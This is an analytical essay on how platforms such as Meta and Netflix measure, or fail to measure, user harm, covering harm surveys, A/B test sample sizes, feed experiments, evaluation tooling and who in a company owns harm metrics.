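Harm looked much worse in Meta's own surveys than in its prevalence reports. In the older survey, TRIPS, people who had experienced a problem in the past week rated how bad it was, and a separate question covered whether people had heard about the problem from others. People could also answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago", which reduced over-reporting by letting them report older experiences separately.

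Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He gave the US Senate the survey's internal pages and other material, with notes, as *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023). According to the notes, one Facebook presentation used 2018 data to show that two in five users had a bad experience in any given week. Users in that study also rated borderline content, which the rules allowed, just as harmful as content that broke the rules.

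Béjar's team helped create a broader survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, which Instagram ran in the summer of 2021. Instagram's internal slides on the survey (2024), made public as a court exhibit, list 22 problems, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances and seeing someone harm themselves or threaten to. Each person answered questions about five of these, chosen at random. Particle.news puts the sample at nearly 238,000 people, all aged 13 to 15, but the slides give results for every age group up to 45 and over.

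In the previous seven days, 51.6% of respondents had encountered at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The share was 54.1% among respondents aged 13 to 15 and 57.3% among those aged 16 and 17, but 31.2% among those aged 45 and over.

On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other senior managers that 51% of Instagram users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the past week. His description overstates the harm the survey found, because the survey's 22 problems also included crashes, too many advertisements and trouble posting a photo. But no respondent was asked about all 22, so the share who had experienced at least one must have been higher than 51.6%.

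The email's figures for teenagers need a correction that Béjar himself later pointed out. They are shares of the teenagers who had reported at least one problem, not of all teenagers. Multiplying them by 54.1%, the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had reported one, gives roughly the right answer:

| Reported by 13- to 15-year-olds for the past 7 days | Figure in the email | Approximate share of the whole age group |
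|---|---|---|
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| Unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |

The slides support the corrected numbers, showing that 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys in this age group had been bullied, and that 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves. One in eight 13- to 15-year-olds had received an unwanted sexual advance in a single week, which is still a very high rate.

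Meta spokesman Andy Stone objected that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely, according to a press report reposted by afridaynews (2023). Meta's lawyers also challenged the survey's credibility at the New Mexico trial. Because the sample was worldwide, the rate for American teenagers could be higher or lower. The missing definition is a weaker objection, because only the person who receives an advance can say whether it was unwanted.

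### Why both sets of numbers can be right

Prevalence is a share of views, while the surveys report a share of people, and each person sees many posts. If 0.05% of views are of posts that break the rules, someone who sees 2,000 posts a week will see one such post a week on average. If these posts are spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one among n posts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the prevalence.

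| Prevalence | Rule-breaking posts per person per week | People who see at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.10% | 2 | 86% |

The table lists each kind of harm separately, so a user's total exposure is higher than any single figure in it. In the second quarter of 2026, graphic violence made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, and nudity made up 0.07–0.08%. If few posts fall into both categories, someone who sees 2,000 posts a week would see five or six that contain one or the other.

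In practice, exposure is probably uneven. If 100 people each see 2,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.05%, they will see 100 bad posts between them. Distributed at random, those posts would reach about 63 people. If the feed instead showed ten bad posts to each of ten people, the other 90 would see none, and the harm to the ten might be much worse. Prevalence is the same in both cases, but a survey can distinguish them because it counts the people affected.

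The surveys also count experiences that the rules allow. Béjar told Zuckerberg that his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen". It upset her deeply but was far from breaking the rules. The surveys also count teenagers who feel worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts, which breaks no rule either.

A sample of posts drawn from feeds would also miss most of the harm that happens in private messages. In the BEEF survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances said that it happened in private messages, and 93.8% did not know the sender.

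Béjar asked in his email why prevalence and TRIPS differed so much, and whether enforcing the rules might deal with only "a single digit percentage" of what was harming people. He wrote that Meta did not know what share of the content people experienced as harassment or racism broke its rules. The arithmetic explains how prevalence can be tiny when a large share of people are affected, but it can't be used to work out how much of the content they experienced as harmful broke the rules.

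Tennessee alleges in its complaint that Meta publicised low prevalence figures for harmful posts to create a façade of safety. Testifying at the Oakland trial in August 2026, Adam Mosseri denied hiding safety information from the public (Yu, Schulze and Najib, 2026, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*). Even a correct percentage can mislead parents, who are likely to take 0.05% to mean that their child will almost never see a harmful post.

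### Whether the numbers reached launch decisions

Meta clearly measured harm, and in some respects measured it well, so the companies' reply refutes the claim that nobody did. The reply would also answer the criticism of launch tests if a bad result from the safety teams could stop or change a product.

Arturo Béjar, a former Instagram engineer, told the Oakland jury that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on the number of users and how long they stayed (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). He also said there were "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users suspected to be under 13. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he had seen several internal surveys of teenagers' experiences, but said it was hard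 to get changes made that would address the risks.

Meta denied the states' allegations and argued that Béjar's opinions went beyond the scope of his work, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). Its lawyer told jurors that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers and had tried to address them. During cross-examination, another Meta lawyer asked Béjar whether he had "solved" any of the problems he worked on. He said nobody had, although his colleagues were well qualified. His answer supports Meta's point that the problems are hard, but it doesn't explain why pay should depend so heavily on user numbers.

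The jury never decided between them, because a week after Béjar's testimony Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end the trial and settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

Internal documents show that harm metrics did reach one level of decision-making. Instagram tested whether its well-being teams' changes from the first half of 2021 had made a difference to users by giving the BEEF survey both to ordinary users and to a holdout that had not received the changes. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People with the changes reported seeing less disturbing violence and having less trouble posting, but more concerns about data privacy.

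The survey came too late to decide individual launches. People answered it in early July, and the analysis began on 7 September. A launch test that started in July would have finished weeks before the analysis began.

TRIPS ran continuously and was better suited to the job. Its internal page from around the start of 2021 says that product teams could use it to validate experiments. But the page also lists, among the aims for the next two years, an "experimentation framework" for testing how product changes affect what users perceive. Another page was titled "So You Want to Goal on TRIPS", which suggests that teams chose whether to make the survey a target.

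In November 2020, Béjar and his colleagues proposed that Instagram regularly measure bad experiences and set formal goals for reducing them. This was feasible in principle, since Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how much harassment users say they experience. Béjar writes that the company gave the work more resources but did not adopt all of the recommendations.

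## The view that harm is too rare or slow to show up in experiments

A survey such as TRIPS or BEEF can stop a launch only if an ordinary A/B test can detect a change in the answers. Many people who run experiments inside the companies doubt that it can. A two-week test on a few hundred thousand users shows whether people click more, but few of those users will suffer a serious harm in that time, and some harms take years to develop.

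### How many users a test needs

Two groups of users will differ slightly by chance even if the company treats them identically. To work out how many users they need to tell a real change from chance, experimenters use a rule of thumb that *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes as widely adopted in universities and industry:

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance, which measures how much users differ from one another, and δ is the smallest change the test should detect.

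Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) show where the 16 comes from in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. The difference between two group averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of σ√(2/n). Experimenters usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that only 5% of changes with no effect appear significant. For a test to detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and they round the 15.7 up to 16.

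For something that either happens to a user or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of users it happens to. If 20% of users click on something, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A 1% relative increase would move the rate to 20.2%, so δ is 0.002 and the test needs 16 × 0.16 / 0.002² = 640,000 users per group.

Changes in a harm that reaches 0.05% of users, or one in 2,000, are much harder to detect. A 1% relative change is a difference of 0.000005, and detecting it takes about 320 million users per group. The invented platform in the launch example has only 100 million users in total. Detecting a 10% relative change takes a hundredth as many users, or about 3.2 million per group, because the rule divides by the square of δ.

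Researchers usually express changes in survey scores in standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs 16 / 0.05² = 6,400 answers per group. If 1% of people reply, it has to ask 640,000 people per group.

| What the test measures | Starting level | Change to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20% of users | 1% | 640,000 users |
| A rare harm | 0.05% of users | 1% | 320 million users |
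| The same rare harm | 0.05% of users | 10% | 3.2 million users |
| Unwanted sexual advances in the past week | 13% of users aged 13 to 15 | 10% | 10,700 answers |
| Well-being score | Any | 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 answers |

Google's Amir Najmi describes large online services as "data-rich but information-poor" (Najmi, 2016, *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*). They have billions of records, but each user who doesn't experience a rare event adds very little information about how often it happens.

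A metric measured on too few users can also mislead. Kohavi and his co-authors point out that as a test's chance of detecting a real effect falls below 10%, the probability that a statistically significant result points in the wrong direction approaches 50%. Alarms from such a noisy harm metric would be almost random, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore them.

But Najmi's article also contains a reason not to give up on measuring rare harms. Many free services earn their money from rare events, such as occasional print orders on a photo-storage site. Their revenue metrics have the same statistical problem, but nobody concludes that these services should leave revenue out of their tests.

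Najmi also explains that companies want to detect changes as small as 1% because serving another user costs them almost nothing, so a 1% rise in activity can mean a much larger rise in profit. Medical researchers often accept far less precision. He mentions a study of happiness and mortality, widely taken as definitive, whose range for deaths from heart disease ran from −13% to +10%. By that standard, a test that could rule out only rises in harm of 10% or more would be well worth running.

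### Surveys that found no change in well-being

Facebook has run surveys large enough to meet these requirements. Cunningham and colleagues cite one from 2018 that compared users who had the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with users who had been kept off it for six months. The survey covered 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being. If half the answers came from each group, it could have detected an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, so a large effect over those six months is unlikely. The survey also didn't find the benefit that Zuckerberg had claimed for the ranking.

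This result is typical. According to the same workshop summary, changes to ranking usually shift broad outcomes such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Satisfaction with the product is nearly as hard to shift. A Facebook document from 2020 described the company's sentiment metrics as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

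An effect too small to detect may still matter. On a ten-point well-being scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. That could mean one user in ten dropped by a full point, which would be 10 million people on the invented platform. A survey with a few thousand answers would probably miss an effect this small.

### The experiments during the 2020 election

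The best-known evidence that feeds have little effect on attitudes comes from studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Meta worked with outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chose 15 more researchers. The academics took no money from Meta, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

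Three of the experiments each changed the feeds of consenting users for about three months:

| Change to the feed | Users | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Content from untrustworthy sources up 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram | None detected on polarisation or political attitudes |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Share of like-minded content down from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected on eight measures |
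| Posts from untrustworthy sources removed | Nearly 16,000 | Exposure down about 70% | None detected on ten measures per platform |

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment. Its sample sizes come from a summary by Princeton's policy school (SPIA, 2023). Users who got the newest posts first also spent much less time on the platforms.

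The second experiment gave unusually precise results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight attitudes, and its sample could have detected a change in polarisation as small as 0.019. By the rule of thumb, the smallest detectable change for a sample of that size would be about 0.037. The extra precision probably comes from surveying the same people before the experiment, which removes much of the variation between them. A company could do the same with its own surveys.

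The third experiment appeared only in July 2026, when Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues published *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. Attitudes did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from such sources, though the estimates for that group were less precise.

Critics have focused on what the control groups saw. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues note that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a different Meta dataset, they estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views in the ordinary feed fell by about 24%. Users with the normal algorithm therefore saw less untrustworthy news than usual, which may explain much of that algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed. Bagchi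 and colleagues acknowledge that their period and their definition of untrustworthy news don't exactly match those of the experiment.

This objection weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, because the experiment found no difference in attitudes even though the emergency changes probably widened the gap between the two feeds.

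The same emergency changes are a bigger problem for the removal experiment, because they narrowed the gap between the groups. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu makes this point in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). He adds that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The experiment also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice. For Covid vaccines, he cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

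A separate experiment on X suggests why turning a feature off may not reveal what it has done. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on a combined measure. People who switched the other way didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off.

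The estimate for people who switched the algorithm on is based on about 1,200 users and has a range of 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller. Well-being and polarisation did not change in either direction. Even so, the result shows a weakness in any test that takes something away from long-standing users. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own experiment, which could not measure the effects of years of earlier Facebook use.

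### Spillover and hidden minorities

Companies can partly address delay by keeping a holdout group for longer, as some have done to learn how ranking changes affect retention. Longer tests don't help when the harm spreads to people outside the test group. The standard calculation of a test's effect assumes that how the company treats one user doesn't affect another, which is often false on a social network.

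A company could test a change on 5% of its users and not detect that it makes people who harass others 20% more active. If the harassers' victims are spread evenly across the test group and everyone else, each user receives about 1% more harassment whichever group they are in. The test would show no difference in harassment received between the groups, but harassment would rise by 20% once the change launched to everyone.

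People who write posts also adapt. A writer who gets more replies from 5% of their readers has little reason to change style, but may become more insulting if the whole audience rewards insults. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say they respond to ranking in ways that tests on individual users don't capture. A company can instead launch a change in only some countries, but it then has dozens of countries to compare rather than millions of people.

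The average result of a test can hide a badly affected minority, just as prevalence can. Suppose 95 of 100 users see one harmful video a week and the other five see 50 each, for an average of 3.45. A new ranking halves the number for the 95 and raises it to 55 for the five. The average falls to about 3.2, so the test shows an improvement, even though the users who already saw the most harmful videos now see more.

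Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real feeds. According to UTS, 23% of American Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user.

An effect concentrated in a minority of users can be easier to detect by looking only at that minority. If a 1% average change comes from a 10% change in a tenth of users, detecting it takes a hundredth as many people from that tenth. Since only one user in ten belongs to the group, the whole test can be ten times smaller. But the experimenter has to know which group to look at. Nyhan and colleagues examined 272 subgroup effects and found none significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without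 that correction, they would have expected about 14 false positives.

Survey wording can also make harm hard to detect. Several workshop participants had found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, nearly everyone answered 4 or 5. The bias from wording largely cancels out in an A/B test because both groups answer the same question. But if almost everyone gives a post top scores, the question won't detect a change for the worse.

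### Harms that do move in tests

One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". It is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but very hard to raise teenagers' general well-being. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being did not change.

According to the table of sample sizes, an experiment needs millions of users to detect a change in a rare harm, but some harms are common. In Meta's survey, 13% of the youngest teenagers reported receiving an unwanted sexual advance in a single week. To detect a 10% relative change in that rate, Instagram would need about 10,700 answers from that age group in each arm of the experiment. That is a large survey, but well within Meta's reach, since the company collected nearly 238,000 responses in the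 summer of 2021.

The experiment with like-minded sources also detected much smaller changes in exposure to harm than one might expect from the sample-size rule. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and posts containing slurs fell from 0.034% to 0.030%. The drop in slurs was statistically significant with fewer than 12,000 users in each group.

This was possible because many people saw the slurs even though few posts contained them. Someone who sees 267 posts a day, the average in the control group, sees about 24,000 in three months, and about eight of those contain a slur. Almost every participant therefore contributed some information. The figure of 3.2 million applies to a harm that reaches only 0.05% of users. A harm that makes up 0.05% of views, spread evenly across users, reaches 63% of them in a week. Detecting a 1% change in that share would take about 94,000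 users per group, far fewer than the same test on clicks would need.

Facebook has also measured changes in exposure within the length of a normal launch test. According to Cunningham and colleagues, in 2020 it tried ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time. Views of misinformation fell 12% during a 15-day test.

Pooling several changes helps when each has only a small effect. If 100 launches in a year each raise a harm by 0.1%, no single test will detect the increase, but together they raise the harm by more than 10%, which a large holdout can detect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) pooled five alternative rankings in this way, using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election.

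Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Only two had a significant effect individually. Well-being did not change, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would adapt their posts to it and it would also work on phones.

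Few outsiders can run experiments like this. Tucker and Allen observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that testing a platform's features usually requires the platform's cooperation, which is rarely given. The companies have by far the largest samples, so they are best placed to overcome the sample-size problem.

### Labelling millions of posts

Measuring exposure to harmful posts requires a way to identify them. If reviewers labelled a random sample of views, detecting a 10% change in a prevalence of 0.05% would take at least 3.2 million labels per group. At 30 seconds a post, labelling both groups would take about 53,000 hours, or a year's work for 27 people.

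Classifiers can label every post, but small errors matter a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 0.05% of views are of harmful posts, it flags about 1.04% of all views, and more than 95% of those flags are false alarms. A 10% rise in harm then increases the number of flagged views by only 0.4%, and a test needs more than 100 million views per group to detect that increase.

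The two methods work better together. The classifier can flag the suspicious 1% of posts, and reviewers can check only those. The test then needs about 4 million views per group, but reviewers would check only about 42,000 of them, and the total work falls from 53,000 hours to about 700. The test still misses harmful posts that the classifier doesn't flag. But Facebook had classifiers and trained reviewers well before 2020, so the work of labelling was never a good reason to leave common kinds of harmful content out of launch tests.

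Language models have made the job easier still, because they can apply a new written definition of harm without new labelled examples. In 2024 the participants in Cunningham's workshop agreed that such models would probably be cheaper and faster than human labellers, though they disagreed about how much people should remain involved. Two years later, Stray and colleagues reported using classifiers based on language models to score posts as people opened their feeds. In one of their rankings, GPT-4o identified posts that challenged political stereotypes, and in another a language model judged whether both Republicans and Democrats would find a post valuable. These university researchers did this on three platforms they don't control, so the platforms can do it in their own A/B tests.

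Cheaper labels don't help until a company has defined harm for its product and set a limit that somebody is willing to defend. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who test systems built on language models for demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of social groups. All 12 had rejected publicly available tests as unsuited to their product. For example, a test of stereotypes about race may contain none that would come up in a workplace assistant. One interviewee said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

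### Where the difficulty is real

The experimenters are right that some catastrophes are too rare to show up in experiments. If one user in a million comes to serious harm during a two-week test, detecting a 10% rise would take about 1.6 billion users per group. Companies shouldn't wait for that many participants before acting. They have to look for such harms in other ways, such as investigating individual cases or trying dangerous requests on a chat model before release. A two-week test also largely misses slow changes in well-being and harms that spread through a network, so finding no significant effect on them reveals very little about whether a product change is safe.

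None of this applies to exposure to harmful posts, unwanted messages or other experiences that a large share of users report every week. Companies have measured these in tests of ordinary size, sometimes within two weeks. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said some harms go unmeasured because their time was limited, so they put off measuring harms they did not already know how to fix.

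## The view that inherited tools and divided teams are to blame

A company can leave harm out of its tests without anyone deciding to. If its software computes only utility metrics and the staff who study harm have no say over launches, measuring harm takes extra work that no one is assigned to do.

### The Netflix Prize and prediction error

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million one-to-five-star ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Contestants had to predict millions of other ratings that Netflix kept secret.

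Netflix scored the predictions by root mean squared error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared miss. If four predictions miss by 0, 1, 1 and 2 stars, the squares are 0, 1, 1 and 4, their average is 1.5, and the RMSE is about 1.22 stars. Guessing each film's average rating gave an RMSE of about 1.05, and Netflix's own system scored about 0.95. After three years of work by thousands of teams, the winning team reached about 0.86 in September 2009, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star over Netflix's system.

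The contest drew many researchers to the problem. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender*, a paper on blending the contest's methods, dates the popularity of research on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from many people's ratings, to the announcement of the Prize. Everyone could see who was ahead from a single number, RMSE, computed on shared data. But RMSE measures only how accurate the predictions are. A system gets as much credit for correctly predicting that a teenager will give five stars to a film that glorifies self-harm as for correctly predicting five stars for a comedy.

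The contest itself caused harm that its score could not measure. Netflix had removed customers' names and altered some of the data, but in 2007 Vitaly Shmatikov and Arvind Narayanan identified individual customers by matching their ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. Four customers sued in 2009, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest the next year.

Netflix also made little use of the winning entry, a blend of hundreds of models. The company said the added accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting it into production (FlowingData, 2012). According to Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm*, Netflix did adopt two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest, which together had an RMSE of 0.88. Its engineers first had to rework them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, because contestants had built them for 100 million.

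By then many customers were streaming films. In the DVD business, a star rating had been the main sign that a customer had watched a film, but now Netflix could see what people played. It came to judge changes by A/B tests of retention and viewing, and in 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. Netflix had dropped the measure it made famous, but the replacements were also utility metrics.

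### What the software computes by default

The software that engineers and students use to build recommenders still measures prediction error. Surprise, an open-source Python library for predicting ratings, offers four measures of accuracy. Its standard cross-validation function, which tests a model repeatedly on different parts of the data, reports RMSE and the average size of the error unless the programmer chooses other measures.

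RecBole, another open-source library, is mainly used to rank items. By default it computes five measures of whether the items a person went on to choose appear near the top of the list. It can also measure how much of the catalogue the recommendations cover and whether they favour already popular items, but only if the programmer adds those measures by name. Neither library has a built-in measure of exposure to harmful content.

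Libraries for evaluating recommenders leave out harm mostly because of the data it requires. To compute accuracy, a library needs only a list of who rated or clicked on what, which every recommender has. To compute harm, it would also need labels for abusive items or survey answers, which differ from one product to the next.

Commercial dashboards have a similar bias. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees often mentioned "North Star" metrics, the headline numbers that a company or team tries to raise. According to the paper, these metrics typically come from analytics firms such as Mixpanel. These firms' software records what users do in an app and uses those records to calculate figures such as retention, but it doesn't record whether users leave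 upset or satisfied.

Defaults like these can explain why a start-up begins by counting clicks, but they explain much less about the largest platforms, which can afford to build their own experiment software and had survey results and classifiers to put into it. A company can also create its own default if it wants one, as Spotify did with routine checks on its critical business metrics.

### Dozens of fairness metrics and no agreed limit

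Engineers who look for an alternative to accuracy may find too many. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, note that researchers had recently introduced dozens of fairness metrics with little guidance on choosing among them. An engineer has to decide whether a recommender should be fair to the people who receive recommendations or to those whose work it recommends, whether to compare whole groups or similar individuals, and what standard to compare them against.

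These choices can reverse the result. Suppose women make up 20% of the artists on a music service and attract 30% of the listening, and the service gives them 25% of its recommendations. That is more than their share of artists but less than their share of listening. An engineer who knows only one of these metrics will miss the other result.

Smith and Beattie, one of whom worked at Spotify, write that a team may feel rushed to "just choose one". They describe an existing decision tree meant to help, but using it requires deciding whether an intervention is "punitive or assistive", a distinction few engineers have learned to make. Its designers also made it for yes-or-no classifications, and a ranked list rarely has a right answer to check against, apart from what users engaged with.

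The problem extends beyond fairness. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest covered seven other principles, including the avoidance of harm. Only a quarter of the measures assessed how people interact with a system's output. The papers also gave little guidance on how bad a result has to be before a developer should change the design.

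A measure can't work as a guardrail without a set limit. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended fairness tools to engineers, who asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often he had no clear answer or legal standard to give them.

The organisers of EvalRS, a series of events on testing recommenders, tried to use contests to broaden what people measure. More than 150 people in 50 teams entered the first competition in 2022. One of its themes was slice-based metrics, which measure performance separately for different groups, so that a good average can't hide poor results for one of them. Another was behavioural tests, which check what a recommender does in particular situations.

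*EvalRS 2023. Well-Rounded Recommender Systems For Real-World Deployments* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2023) then described plans for a half-day event without a fixed target. Teams would get data on songs, including their emotional tone and lyrics, and could win money for a new metric or a thorough analysis.

EvalRS addressed a weakness of the Netflix Prize but had a fraction of its reach. More than 5,000 teams had submitted entries to Netflix. An open-ended contest also gives later researchers no single score to beat. Many of the added measures still concern utility. For example, a slice-based accuracy metric can show that a service recommends worse music to some listeners, but not that the music harms them.

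### What papers on AI agents measure

Research on agents has developed a similar imbalance. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025. They recorded which kinds of metric each paper used:

| Kind of metric | Share of papers | Examples |
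|---|---|---|
| Technical | 83% | Tasks completed, speed |
| Safety and governance | 53% | Failure rates, robustness, explainability, compliance |
| Human-centred | 30% | Trust, ease of use |
| Economic | 30% | Cost savings, return on investment |

Only 5% of the papers followed an agent over time. Technical metrics were also much more standardised. Of these, 72% referred to a formal benchmark, whereas only 18% of the human-centred metrics used a validated instrument, such as a tested questionnaire. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues see a bias towards metrics that can be scored automatically and displayed on a leaderboard. RMSE also had these strengths.

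The 53% for safety overstates how many papers measured harm. A paper qualified if it measured any of several things, including robustness, explainability and recovery from errors. A test of whether an agent retries when a web page fails to load could count as a safety metric, even if nobody checked whether the agent might pay the wrong person. The review also covers only papers, and it includes the caveat that companies' unpublished tests may look different.

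Some of the review's percentages are inconsistent. It reports technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, so the overall share should lie between those figures, but it gives 83%. For human-centred metrics, it gives 34% and 57% for the two groups but 30% overall. Some shares may come from a different set of papers, since the review screened 138 and kept 84. Technical metrics lead in all of these figures, so the imbalance is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

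Even so, the academic papers support the view that tools are to blame. Most university researchers don't lose revenue if an agent does badly on a harm metric, yet they too mostly measured what was easy to score.

### Who owns a metric

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). The interviewees worked on fairness or other ethical questions about AI at 19 organisations. More than half did this work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One described the usual response to a new problem as "Whose job is this?"

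Volunteers struggled to get credit for this work in their performance reviews. Those in product teams often had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), so someone who had prevented harm might have nothing to report in those terms.

Growth metrics have owners whose jobs depend on them. Dave (a pseudonym), who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job. Early on, someone had told him that if he could ever get the chief executive to tie a North Star metric to ethics or fairness, it "would have just changed everything".

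Another interviewee, called James, had been an intern at a company that depended on engagement. His team studied whether to make the company's AI products more responsible by adding friction (steps that slow users down). To persuade the company, the team had to show that leaving friction out would lose it more money than adding it. James never saw evidence that strong. Without such evidence, the company kept favouring whatever raised engagement, so the burden of proof fell entirely on the people who wanted to reduce harm.

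Researchers and product teams can each expect the other to check for harm. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 computing researchers with experience at 12 technology companies in 2023 for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. Many thought product teams should assess the harm, since those teams decide how to use the research. Some researchers didn't know whether a product would use their work, and one blamed confidentiality agreements between teams in the same company. Ali and colleagues heard of product staff who treated ethics as "somebody else's problem".

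Frequent reorganisations make it harder to settle who is responsible. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. People who rely on persuasion also lose the contacts they have built up whenever a company reshuffles its teams.

### Who can stop a launch

According to Ali and colleagues, product managers usually control the time, money and staff that a harm test would need. Few seemed hostile to such a test. One interviewee said teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Many asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the release.

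A director whom the paper calls Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and "there are launch metrics". Academics had repeatedly criticised algorithms from his part of the company for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

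Guidelines don't help much if the people who write them have no authority to enforce them. One researcher told Deng and colleagues about a team that built facial recognition into an internal tool and disregarded the research group's guidelines. The researcher said the developers "can basically ignore us" because they reported to a general manager outside research.

Rakova and colleagues put the problem to 13 small groups at a workshop during a machine-learning conference. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. Some companies have taken smaller steps. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described compulsory assessments at the start of a project, with a committee reviewing sensitive uses. Deng and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, report that the company requires an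 impact assessment before launching any AI feature. An assessment can make a team think about harm early, but the team can complete one without measuring anything.

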